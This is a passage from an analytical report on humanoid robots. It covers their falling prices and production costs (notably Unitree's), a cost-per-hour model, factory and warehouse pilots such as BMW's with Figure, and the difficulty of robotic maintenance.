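| Physical Intelligence's Olympics entry, December 2025 | Turning a sock inside out | 176 demonstrations, or about 8 hours | 52% average success over all its challenges |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuums | About 1 hour of robot data per task | 99% success |
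| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten short tasks | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds per task | 59% average success |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the actual trend may be stronger or weaker than the table shows. Skild AI's comparison is fairer because it used the same tasks. In that comparison, one video replaced about 380 teleoperated demonstrations.

Robots have also become less sensitive to their surroundings. For a trade show in March 2026, Generalist AI had only a few days to prepare a robot that put a phone into its box and took it out again, and did no training in the exhibition hall. This impressed roboticists because a change of lighting could ruin many earlier demonstrations. The company's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that new backgrounds are basically a solved problem for Generalist. But a robot that had learned to pack a backpack with a zipper might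 still fail with one that has buckles.

Much of the remaining setup involves choosing a suitable job, connecting the robot to the customer's other machines and deciding what it should do when it fails, rather than teaching it movements. Ultra says its robots begin useful work within hours at existing workstations, but it also divides packing into smaller subtasks to suit different customers' procedures. Engineers also have to find out why a neural network fails, which can be harder than finding a mistake in a conventional program.

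Companies also have to test the robot after training it. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, a company needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. At 40 seconds per attempt, the original pace of Galbot's warehouse robot, that takes more than three hours, compared with only five minutes to train the robot on a new item. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 attempts, or 33 hours, and someone may have to put the item back on the shelf each time.

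## What robots cost to buy and to use

Setting up and testing a robot costs money beyond its purchase price. The purchase price is easier to trace because Unitree had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. Its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives an average price per humanoid of 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 and 166,400 yuan (about $23,200) in 2025, a fall of 72%.

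Hindustan Times calls this a fall in the robots' average cost, which is true only for the buyer. Unitree's humanoids brought in 867.8 million yuan in 2025, as Reuters also reports, and the company counted 5,215 of them as sold. Dividing one by the other gives the 166,400 yuan, so the figure is a selling price. (Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids that year, but customers had yet to accept nearly 300 of them.) The accounts also show what the company spent on making the robots it sold:

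| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Average production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 |

Over the two years, the price fell by 427,000 yuan and the production cost by only about 12,000, so nearly all of the 72% price cut came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. The company considers the 2023 price not comparable with later ones because it sold only five robots then, when humanoids were scarce. From 2024 to 2025, the price fell by 36% and the production cost by 23%.

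Part of that fall comes from selling smaller robots. The first five were H1s, which Unitree (2026) lists at about 1.8 meters and 47 kilograms. In May 2024 the company launched the G1, which is 1.32 meters tall and weighs 35 kilograms, and soon became the main seller. Unitree attributes the falling average price to this shift, cheaper production, and price cuts it made in 2025 as competition grew. It does not publish sales by model, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much each factor contributed.

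*Humanoid robots enter mass market* (ECNS, 2026) reports that the average price of Leju Robotics' Kuavo series fell by nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan. If like-for-like prices at Unitree fell at the same rate, the shift to smaller models would explain about a third of its 36% drop. Data from one competitor is weak evidence, but a fall of about a quarter in a year is probably a better guide to the trend than a fall of 72% in two years.

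Lower production costs do not automatically bring equal price cuts either. Between 2023 and 2025, the average production cost of Unitree's four-legged robots fell by 39%, but their average price fell by only 21%. In 2025 the company still kept 63% of the price of its humanoids as gross profit, so a competitor could force large price cuts without any technical progress. Unitree warns investors that this may happen if demand from businesses that rent out robots weakens.

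Other makers have less room to cut prices. Leju and UBTech, another Chinese maker, had gross margins of about 40% across all their products in 2025 and still lost money after paying for research, sales and management. Some current prices are therefore too low to cover a maker's full costs. Even Unitree is spending much more on AI models. Its research spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times that of a year earlier, and its net profit fell by 17% although revenue rose by 70%, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

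### What a robot costs in 2026

The cheapest humanoids now cost less than many laptops. The Chinese starting prices below come from ECNS in June 2026 and from 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, a report on Unitree's investor presentation in August. AgiBot's figure is an upper estimate because some of the company's revenue may have come from products other than humanoids. It took in nearly 2 billion yuan and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*.

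| Robot | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) | Starting price, June 2026 |
| Unitree R1, two-armed version | 26,900 yuan (about $4,000) | Starting price, June 2026 |
| Unitree R1 Air | 29,900 yuan (about $4,400) | Starting price, August 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 yuan (about $12,500) | Starting price, August 2026 |
| Astribot T1, for industry | 89,900 yuan (about $13,300) | Starting price, June 2026 |
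| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Advertised price for home buyers |
| AgiBot humanoids | At most 206,000 yuan (about $31,000) | Average, first half of 2026 |
| Leju Kuavo | 308,100 yuan (about $43,000) | Average, 2025 |

Neither the Figure 03 nor Reflex's wheeled humanoid appears to have a published price. Robots from outside China that are comparable to Unitree's cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

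A robot's starting price is for its most basic version. The G1 has between 23 and 43 powered joints depending on the version, and the starting price of 85,000 yuan (about $12,500) is presumably for the one with the fewest. Unitree's average customer in 2025 paid about twice that. The G1 also overheats quickly when it carries a load, so a buyer who needs steady work should expect to pay more than the starting price.

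Humanoid robots cost far less than they did in the mid-2000s. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told Hindustan Times that one of his first humanoids cost around $1 million at that time. A comparable robot from Unitree or AgiBot now costs about $50,000 and is better.

### What the money buys

Each powered joint needs an actuator, which usually combines a motor, gearbox, sensors and control electronics. A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, according to Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026). The consultancy projects that in 2035 the parts of an advanced, full-size humanoid will cost about $11,000, including $4,000 for the body's actuators. It expects the market for hand actuators to be about a third the size of the market for body actuators, which suggests about $1,300 per robot for hand actuators. The rest would cover the frame, cameras and other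 sensors, computer, battery and wiring.

In 2025, materials made up 82% of the robot manufacturer Unitree's production cost, labor 8% and overheads 10%, according to its accounts. These figures combine humanoids with four-legged robots and components sold separately. Mechanical parts, such as machined and cast metal, accounted for about half of the spending on materials. Electronics such as chips and circuit boards accounted for 22%, and batteries, wires and other electrical parts for another 22%.

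Workers assemble Unitree's robots mostly by hand, and at the end of 2025 the company's machinery was worth only 11 million yuan, about $1.6 million. Labor makes up 8% of the production cost, so automating assembly could save at most that much. Further large savings have to come from cheaper parts or designs that need fewer of them.

Other industries have made some of the parts cheap. Makers of consumer drones needed small, strong, efficient motors, which robot makers could adapt for arms and fingers, and electric cars created a huge market for better batteries. Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, told ECNS that carmakers' existing suppliers can provide more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gearboxes. One such supplier, Shuanglin, makes the motors that slide car seats. It has begun to make humanoids' roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into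 a straight push, because cutting the threads and gears takes much the same skill as its work on seat motors.

Unitree makes most of its core components itself, and uses many of the same component designs in its humanoids and its four-legged robots. It sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, so its humanoids benefited from mass production before they sold in large numbers. Wang Xingxing, who runs the company, told investors that larger orders have also strengthened its bargaining position with suppliers.

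### Hands, gears, magnets and trade restrictions

Hands are the part most likely to keep a useful robot expensive. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. Suppose a pair costs $5,000 and lasts for 5,000 hours of work. Replacing the hands then adds $1 to the cost of each hour. For a robot that works 5,000 hours a year, that is $5,000 a year, or a quarter of the price of a $20,000 robot. Roland Berger also reports that human-level touch would take more than 100 sensors per hand. A buyer can avoid much of this expense by choosing simple pincers if they can do the job.

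Gearboxes are a bottleneck for some makers. Many robots use harmonic drives, compact gearboxes with almost no play between the teeth, and a few specialized suppliers make them in limited numbers. Long delivery times delay even pilot programs. Roland Berger estimates that actuators and other critical systems have to become 50% to 90% cheaper before humanoids can be widely sold. Unitree makes its own simpler planetary gearboxes and already sells humanoids at a profit, so the estimate seems to apply mainly to stronger and more precise machines.

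Unitree's motors, like those of most robots, contain permanent magnets. China makes most of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, and Reuters reports that it has responded to US trade restrictions with export curbs. If such curbs limited the supply of magnets, motors would become more expensive outside China.

Restrictions on finished robots could matter sooner. In 2026 the United States imposed new restrictions on foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. Unitree's existing models have American approval, but the authorities could bar future ones. The United States accounted for 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, so the company could survive losing that market. American buyers might lose more, because the robots still available to them would be much more expensive.

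Building robots without Chinese parts is also expensive. US rules on technology supply chains could exclude Chinese suppliers of 13 critical components, which Roland Berger estimates would then cost two to three times as much. If only the body's actuators rose this much in price, the parts for Roland Berger's projected 2035 robot would cost $15,000 to $19,000 instead of $11,000. A robot's price may therefore come to depend heavily on the customer's country.

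### Learning curves and forecasts

Forecasters often assume that costs follow a learning curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total number made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q reduces the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 10%, a robot that costs $10,000 after the first 1,000 units would cost $9,000 after 2,000 and $8,100 after 4,000.

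Unitree's figures can be fitted to such a curve, but the result depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Period | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of humanoids | 2023–2025 | 12% |
| Production cost of humanoids | 2023–2025 | 2% |
| Production cost of humanoids | 2024–2025 | 7% |
| Production cost of humanoids, with four-legged robots included in total output | 2024–2025 | 13% |

The first row mostly reflects Unitree's falling profit per robot, which cannot fall forever. The second row starts from five robots. The last two rows use the same costs, and both are defensible because the two kinds of robot share parts. If output doubled five times, a 32-fold increase, a learning rate of 7% would reduce the production cost to 70% of its present level, and a rate of 13% would reduce it to 49%. A learning curve should follow a single product, but none of the rows does, because the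 mix of models changed over these years.

Some parts will become cheaper faster than others. Carmakers buy so many batteries that even a large increase in humanoid production would hardly raise total battery production, so it would do little to lower battery prices. The price of dexterous hands is more likely to fall, since makers have produced relatively few and can double that total quickly.

Forecasts of output are no more reliable. In June, ECNS reported that the research firm GGII expected more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and possibly 200,000. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). To reach 100,000, the industry would need to ship almost four times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third,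 although the two firms may count somewhat differently.

Price forecasts differ partly because consultancies are pricing different robots. IDTechEx expects the average price to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 by 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Unitree's average price was already about $36,000 in 2024. Roland Berger projects that in 2035 an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000, and an entry-level model between 1.2 and 1.4 meters tall will cost $8,000 to $10,000. The G1 is that size and starts at about $12,500, so its price would have to fall by only 20% to 36% in nine years to reach that range. The forecast for full-size robots is harder to check because it depends on strong, durable actuators and hands that are still in development.

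### What an hour of work costs

The cost per human-equivalent hour shows how much the unit price matters. Written out in full, it is

[(P + I) / (Y × H) + R + E + W / N] / s

P is the price of the robot and I is the cost of installing it. The robot lasts Y years and works H hours a year. R is the hourly cost of repairs, E is the hourly cost of energy, and W is the hourly wage of an operator who looks after N robots. s is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

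A hypothetical robot costs $20,000 to buy and $30,000 to install. It works 5,000 hours a year for three years, at 0.4 of human speed. Repairs cost $0.40 an hour and energy $0.20, and an operator paid $20 an hour looks after five robots. Each hour the robot works then costs $1.33 for the purchase, $2.00 for installation, $0.60 for repairs and energy, and $4.00 for the operator, or $7.93 in total. Dividing by 0.4 gives a cost of about $19.80 for the work a person does in an hour.

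| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| No change | $19.80 |
| Robot at half the price, with repairs also halved | $17.70 |
| Installation at half the cost | $17.30 |
| Robot free, with free repairs | $15.50 |
| 20 robots per operator | $12.30 |
| Double the speed | $9.90 |
| 2,000 hours of work a year | $32.30 |

Halving the price of the robot saves about $2 an hour, and a free robot would still cost $15.50 an hour to use. Doubling the robot's speed saves almost $10 an hour, more than getting the robot for free, because it spreads the costs over twice as much work.

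Changes in unit price matter much more for expensive robots. At $130,000, with repairs rising in proportion, the same robot would cost about $43.70 per human-equivalent hour. Cutting the price to $20,000 saves almost $24 per hour, but halving it to $10,000 saves only $2 more. The price also becomes a larger share of the total as other factors improve. With 20 robots per operator and double the speed, the $20,000 robot costs about $6.20 per hour, and purchase and repairs make up 35% of that instead of 22%.

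Some of the assumptions are generous. No humanoid maker has shown that its robots last for 15,000 hours of work. If the customer had to replace the robot every year but could keep the installation, the cost would rise to $26.50. Telexistence's operators in Manila earn less than $2 an hour, and paying remote operators $2 an hour would lower the cost in the example to about $10.80. Energy adds little to the cost, since a robot such as the Figure 03 uses about half a kilowatt.

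Roland Berger's projected operating cost of about $2 an hour is far lower than any of these figures. The formula gives $1.93 for the $20,000 robot if it needs no installation and no operator and works as fast as a person. The $2 is therefore plausible as the cost of keeping a cheap robot running, but a customer would pay that little for an hour's worth of human work only if all three conditions held. IDTechEx expects less than $5 an hour by around 2030 where companies use their robots intensively, but warns against equating an hour of robot work with an hour of human work.

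IDTechEx also calculates that a humanoid can pay for itself in about six months in 2026 with intensive use, or 15 months with moderate use. If prices fell steadily between IDTechEx's 2024 and 2030 figures, the average robot would cost about $80,000 in 2026 and would have to save $160,000 a year to pay for itself in six months. That is the cost of more than two and a half workers at $30 an hour, or about $60,000 a year each. At 40% of human speed, a robot working around the clock would replace fewer than two. Paying for itself in six months would therefore take a much faster or cheaper robot than the average one in this example.

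### Installation and hire in practice

Installation cost is the least certain number in the example because makers of humanoids rarely publish what customers spend on it. Knuhtsen and colleagues' figures for car plants vary widely. If installation cost 70% of the robot's price, as on a standardized welding line, the example's total would be about $17.20 per human-equivalent hour. If it cost four to six times the price, as on a one-of-a-kind line in an existing building, the total would be $28 to $35.

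A general-purpose robot should need less preparation than a welding line, although BMW still had to adapt its plant for one. Generality can also save money later, even if it does not make the robot faster. If the factory changed its products every year and each change required another $30,000 installation, the cost in the example would rise from $19.80 to about $29.80. A robot that could start the new job after a short demonstration would avoid that extra $10, which is almost five times the saving from halving the robot's price.

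Hire prices include many of these costs, but few such prices are public. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, brings a humanoid to customers' homes and charges $60 an hour for cleaning, Hindustan Times reports. If the robot worked at 40% of human speed, customers would pay $150 for the cleaning a person could do in an hour. The price may reflect novelty, transport and staff as much as the robot, so it is weak evidence about costs, but it suggests that a low unit price has not yet made robot cleaning cheap.

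The unit price also matters most in home use, because a household robot stands idle for most of the day. If NEO does two hours of chores a day, its $499 monthly subscription costs about $8.20 per hour of work. At 40% of human speed, that is about $20.50 per human-equivalent hour, even without an operator, and halving the subscription would halve that cost. A factory that ran a robot for 5,000 hours a year at the same monthly price would pay $1.20 per hour of robot time, so it would gain far more from a faster robot than from a cheaper subscription.

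## What robots do in factories and warehouses

Only a small share of humanoid robots still go to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60% went to entertainment, data collection or research, and about 19% to service and guidance, which includes unstaffed pharmacies.

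About 16,000 more humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter. Most of the growth came from robots that serve visitors in parks, shops and other public places, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). AgiBot's fleet at the Chimelong theme parks should reach about 1,000 robots by the end of the year. Counterpoint describes factory and warehouse deployments as still proofs of concept.

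A rival count reported by TechNode (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at 19,100, with more than 70% for "industrial and commercial" use. In Counterpoint's figures, only 37% went to service, manufacturing and logistics combined. Both counts could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform for paying audiences, so the 70% is weak evidence of factory work.

Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Counterpoint put the total at 16,000 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 because it includes only robots taller than 140 centimeters that makers intend for professional work (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge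 24%*). Even many of those did no productive work. The federation's secretary general says research institutions bought some and companies used others to generate training data (The Straits Times, 2026, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

Conventional industrial robots are far more common than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, bringing the total in use to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that about 59% of the new robots went to handling and machine tending. Companies also sell humanoids for these jobs. At the 2025 pace, factories install about 177,000 conventional robots for such work every six months, roughly 45 for each humanoid that went to a factory or warehouse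 in the first half of 2026.

Large orders for humanoids don't show that factories want them. Chinese orders in 2025 totaled more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), and many came from state-owned enterprises, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026). These buyers wanted the robots for places such as power plants and data centers, or for entertainment. In November 2026, a joint venture between Leju and the car-parts maker ZhaoFeng signed a contract worth almost 300 million yuan (about $44 million) with the operator of a sports park. The buyer orders in batches and pays only for what it receives (黄, 2026, *签约近3亿元机器人创新服务平台项目！兆丰股份子公司将提供巡检、软件升级等服务*), so the final sum could be smaller.

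### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The best-known factory deployment is Figure's pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), two Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture for conventional robot arms to weld. Each load had three parts, and the robots had to place each one within 5 millimeters of its correct position.

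Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets. Each cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and it had to get through each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. Figure does not say how often the robots met these targets.

The published totals allow a rough check of the first target. More than 90,000 parts make about 30,000 loads, which over 1,250 hours is 24 loads an hour, or one every 150 seconds. That is a little over half the 43 an hour that a robot working constantly at the target pace would have managed. The robots may have spent part of the difference waiting for the line, so the average doesn't measure their own speed.

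The second and third targets are also hard to meet together. At 24 loads an hour, a robot handles 240 loads in a ten-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, two or three of those would still go wrong, and the robot would have to correct each one itself to avoid an intervention.

BMW Group says that moving the robots from the laboratory to the production line went faster than expected. It had chosen the body shop, which was already highly automated and whose staff were used to new machines. A less automated factory might find the change harder. The robots' hardware failed most often in the forearms, which pack many parts into a small space.

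In June 2026, BMW announced a more varied job for the newer Figure 03. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them on a trolley in the order workers will need them, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The containers may have shifted in transit, so the robot has to find each part by sight and adjust its feet while reaching. BMW is still validating the job and gives no target for the number of robots, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*.

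### Loading machines at ZhaoFeng

ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel bearings in Hangzhou, uses 15 of Leju's Kuavo humanoids to load parts at 15 workstations. Each robot bends down, grasps a metal part, carries it to the production line and bends again to put it down. According to ZhaoFeng, the robots needed about 15,000 training attempts before they could grip the parts reliably. They now handle more than ten types with about 98% success, but only parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimeters.

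A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as few as 10 for a fixed arm, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots therefore work at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed, so if all 15 robots worked without pause, they would load about as many parts as six skilled workers.

The 15 robots almost certainly worked an average of only about 67 hours each in a year, less than two ordinary working weeks. Yicai's *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工* (2026) reports a cumulative total of about 1,000 hours and more than 60,000 parts. If the 1,000 hours are the total for the fleet, each robot loaded about one part a minute. If each robot had worked 1,000 hours, it would have loaded only about four parts an hour, which makes sense only if the robots mostly stood idle or each part passed through many of their stations.

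Much of that work may be recent. ZhaoFeng can now collect more than 40,000 records of robot work a month. If each record covers one loaded part, the robots spend over 400 hours a month loading and could have loaded all 60,000 parts in six or seven weeks at that pace. Most of the year would then have gone to setup, training and short trials, which would help another factory plan a similar project.

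With a 98% success rate, fifteen robots working constantly at this speed would fail about 29 times an hour between them. They may correct some of these failures themselves, but neither account reports how many times people intervened.

ZhaoFeng's chairman, Kong Aixiang, hopes to cut the cycle to 15 seconds within a year. He told Yicai that the investment could then pay for itself in three to four years, much longer than the six to 15 months that IDTechEx calculates for humanoids. At the current speed, the payback would presumably take longer still. ZhaoFeng owns 80% of its joint venture with Leju, so it has a reason to present the robots favorably. Its modest figures for speed and payback are therefore more believable than the success rate it reports.

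### Other factories and warehouses

Agility's Digit, a legged humanoid, started testing at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO in Georgia in 2023. It moves totes, the plastic bins in which warehouses store and carry goods. By August 2026, it had moved over 100,000 totes by Agility's own count (Shimel, 2026, *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*). Digit's accuracy in warehouses is about 98%, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену*, so someone would have to correct about 2,000 of those 100,000 totes. GXO plans to use Digit at two more warehouses in 2027. This plan is better evidence of the robot's value than the number of totes, because GXO has had years to judge it.

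Xiaomi has used humanoids in its own car plant. It reported that they succeeded in 90.2% of attempts in March 2026 and 98% by July, so failures fell from about one attempt in ten to one in 50. According to Astera, a robot then worked a full eight-hour shift there. This is evidence of endurance, but Xiaomi did not disclose the robot's success rate during the shift or how often people intervened.

The table compares these deployments with two shorter tests at electronics factories.

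| Robot and site | Task | Reported output | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Loading sheet metal for welding | Over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Target above 99%, result not given |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading metal parts | Over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours | 98% |
| Digit, GXO | Moving totes | Over 100,000 totes, hours not given | About 98% |
| Xiaomi's humanoid, Xiaomi's car plant | Factory work | One eight-hour shift | 98% before the shift |
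| AgiBot G2, Longcheer | Loading tablets into testing equipment | 64,828 tasks in about 64 hours | 99.99% |
| HMND 01 Alpha, Siemens | Moving containers | 60 containers an hour for over eight hours | Above 90% |

Three of the six robots have a reported success rate of about 98%, and Apptronik's Apollo 2 achieved 96% in tests at Mercedes-Benz plants. AgiBot's robots did far better, at 99.99%. However, they handled identical tablets for six days, while ZhaoFeng's handled more than ten types of part, so AgiBot's higher rate may be due as much to an easier job as to a better robot.

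Reported speeds vary even more. UBTech's Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human on selected tasks, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Shimel. Staff at a robot training center in Liuzhou told Reuters that their machines sort boxes and pack food at about 20% of human speed, Vedomosti reports. In Figure's ten-hour contest, the robot almost matched the intern, though the intern took breaks for lunch and the toilet.

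The robot in that contest probably made more mistakes. A Vedomosti reporter who watched five minutes of the livestream saw it place two packages wrongly. At its average pace it would have handled about 106 packages in that time, a success rate of around 98%. The sample is very small, but the result is in line with the rates from real factories.

These reports give few details about the help robots get from people. The International Federation of Robotics warns that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often require people to control the robots remotely.

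### What happened after the pilots

Pilots that end are also evidence, although companies rarely explain why they ended. BMW Group says its first trial with Figure, in 2024, lasted several weeks and that no robots stayed at the plant afterwards. The longer pilot ended with Figure retiring its whole Figure 02 fleet. BMW then gave the next model a different job, and neither company mentions a humanoid still loading sheet metal.

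BMW's pilot with Figure is better evidence that a humanoid can do the job than that it is worth using one. BMW considers the pilot a success and invited Figure back, so it evidently learned something useful. But if the robots had loaded parts more cheaply than workers, BMW would have had a good reason to put the newer model at the same station.

GXO has tried robots from three makers. Digit is due to go to more sites. Apptronik's Apollo has a letter of intent, not an order, for up to 1,000 robots over four years from 2027. Reflex tested its robot with GXO in 2024, and Vedomosti found no news that the work continued. That doesn't prove the robot failed, since GXO may have preferred a competitor or Reflex may have changed its plans, but it does mean that a list of announced pilots will overstate how many robots are at work.

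Carmakers were among the first to test humanoids, but the federation's secretary general says their pilots involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots". A factory that had found a clearly profitable use for them would probably order more.

### Jobs with just enough variety

Almost all of these robots pick something up and put it somewhere else. Understanding AI cites the roboticist Chris Paxton, who observed that many humanoid deployments fall into four categories: picking and placing fairly rigid objects, turning packages the right way up, packing boxes and folding clothes. Ultra's packing and Weave's laundry work also fit these categories.

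The jobs also vary by about the same amount, enough that a conventional machine would struggle but not so much that current models fail. If they varied less, the customer would buy a conventional machine. At ZhaoFeng, the parts and their positions change but the movement stays much the same. In one case Reuters reported, a robot had learned a job at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting differed slightly. A factory with hundreds of slightly different stations might therefore have to prepare a robot for each.

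A fixed arm is the better choice if the same parts arrive in the same position for long enough. It is faster and has no battery, and it can't fall over. Its disadvantage is that engineers have to adapt the grippers, fixtures and programs whenever the product changes. The number of parts at which this extra setup pays off is

break-even number = extra setup cost ÷ saving per part

Suppose a humanoid costs $6 an hour to run and loads 96 parts an hour, which comes to 6.25 cents per part. A fixed arm costs $3.60 an hour and loads 360 parts, or 1 cent per part. If the arm needs $50,000 more setup, it becomes cheaper overall after about 950,000 parts, or about 2,650 hours of work. The arm would therefore cost less for a plant that runs 5,000 hours a year and keeps the same product for a year. If the product changes after every 60,000 parts and each change requires another $50,000 of work on the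 arm, its cost rises to about 84 cents per part.

Even where a humanoid is cheaper than an arm, a person may be cheaper still. At 15 seconds per part, a worker who costs $20 an hour loads a part for 8.3 cents, slightly more than the humanoid. A worker who costs $10 an hour does it for 4.2 cents, which makes the humanoid uneconomic. This is why many smaller manufacturers still load machines by hand. It also explains why ZhaoFeng cares so much about the 15-second target, at which the humanoid in the example would cost 2.5 cents per part.

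A robot can handle variety without a human-like body. Amazon's Vulcan, the fixed arm that stores and retrieves varied goods, can do this because Amazon could arrange the work area around it. When goods can be brought to the robot, a fixed arm with a good model is usually simpler. A mobile robot becomes more useful when the work is spread over several places, none of which would keep a fixed arm busy.

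Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, makes this argument for his company's wheeled humanoid, AEON. In an interview in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), he says that a large fleet makes sense only if each robot can do several jobs and go wherever the factory needs it. At BMW, AEON's jobs include carrying a spoiler about 100 feet from one production line to another. Robert also describes a plan with the parts maker Schaeffler that could grow to 1,000 robots. The plan will be a good test of his argument, since the robots in the deployments described above mostly did one job each.

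### Working near people

A robot that moves between jobs usually has to move among workers, which is difficult for a legged robot to do safely. When a conventional arm does something dangerous, a worker can press a button that cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm in place. Most legged humanoids need power to stay balanced, so cutting it makes them fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Overheating, an empty battery or a loose cable can also make them fall.

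Agility therefore keeps its working Digit robots in enclosures, away from people. This is safe but removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid. An enclosure takes up floor space, someone has to bring goods to it, and the robot can't walk off to help elsewhere. Inside an enclosure, Digit competes with conveyors and fixed arms.

The company plans to let its robots work around people soon, and to have them slow down or stop when someone comes too close. The added cost depends on how often people are nearby. The robot in the previous section's cost example works at 40% of human speed and costs $19.80 per human-equivalent hour. If people are nearby 30% of the time and the robot works at half speed during that time, its average speed falls to 34% of a person's and the cost rises to about $23.30. If it has to stop whenever people are nearby, the cost rises to about $28.30. A robot that follows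 these rules might do very little work in a crowded workshop.

Stopping is also harder for a robot on legs. It may have to take another step or shift its weight before standing still, and it needs power throughout. Slowing down reduces the risk of a collision but doesn't prevent a fall after a sudden hardware failure, so the robot would still need to keep its distance from people, or be light and soft enough not to injure them. A light robot can lift less, and Hindustan Times notes that one strong enough for hard physical labor is probably dangerous to people nearby.

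A robot on a stable wheeled base stays upright when the power fails, although it can still drop its load or hit someone with its arms. Wheels are also cheaper to design and build than legs. Wheeled robots usually can't handle stairs or rough ground, though Koetsier reports that AEON can climb stairs. Most factory and warehouse floors are flat, so legs add a risk of falling there for little benefit.

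## Whether robots can maintain factories and data centres

A robot that loads parts repeats one movement thousands of times, and after most mistakes it can pick up the next part. Maintenance is much less repetitive. A machine may break down once in several years, and the cause may be hidden behind a cover. A technician who scratches a shaft while pulling off a bearing can make a short stoppage much longer.

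Slow work is also more expensive in maintenance, because production waits for the repair. If the breakdown of any one machine stops a line, then

share of time running = running hours between breakdowns ÷ (running hours between breakdowns + hours per repair)

Suppose a line has 50 machines, each machine breaks down once per 1,000 hours of running, and any breakdown stops the line. The line then stops after every 20 hours of running on average. With four-hour repairs, it runs 83% of the time. If a robot took four times as long over each repair, the line would run only 56% of the time. A slow laundry robot can catch up by working through the night, but the line stays stopped while a repair robot works, so the robot can make up for its low speed only by starting sooner than a technician would.

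Rare faults also give robots little to learn from. ZhaoFeng's humanoids needed about 15,000 training attempts to grip bearing parts reliably. If a factory needs a certain repair ten times a year, it would take 30 years to collect the 300 failure-free attempts that show 99% reliability. Developers would have to train the robots on spare machines and guess which faults to practice.

### The steps of a repair

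Suppose a conveyor stops because a bearing, the part that lets one of its rollers turn freely, has seized. A repair has eight steps:

| Step | What it involves for the bearing |
|---|---|
| Notice | Detect heat, squealing or a rising motor current, ideally before the belt stops |
| Diagnose | Find which bearing has failed, and whether dirt, lost grease or a bent shaft caused it |
| Make safe | Cut the power and lock it off, release the tension in the belt, let hot metal cool |
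| Reach | Get to the roller, remove the guard and fit tools under the belt |
| Take apart | Undo the bolts and pull the bearing off the shaft, to which it may have rusted |
| Replace | Find the matching part, clean and check the shaft, fit the new bearing straight |
| Reassemble | Tighten the bolts correctly, tension the belt and put the guard back |
| Test | Run the conveyor and check that the bearing stays cool and the belt runs straight |

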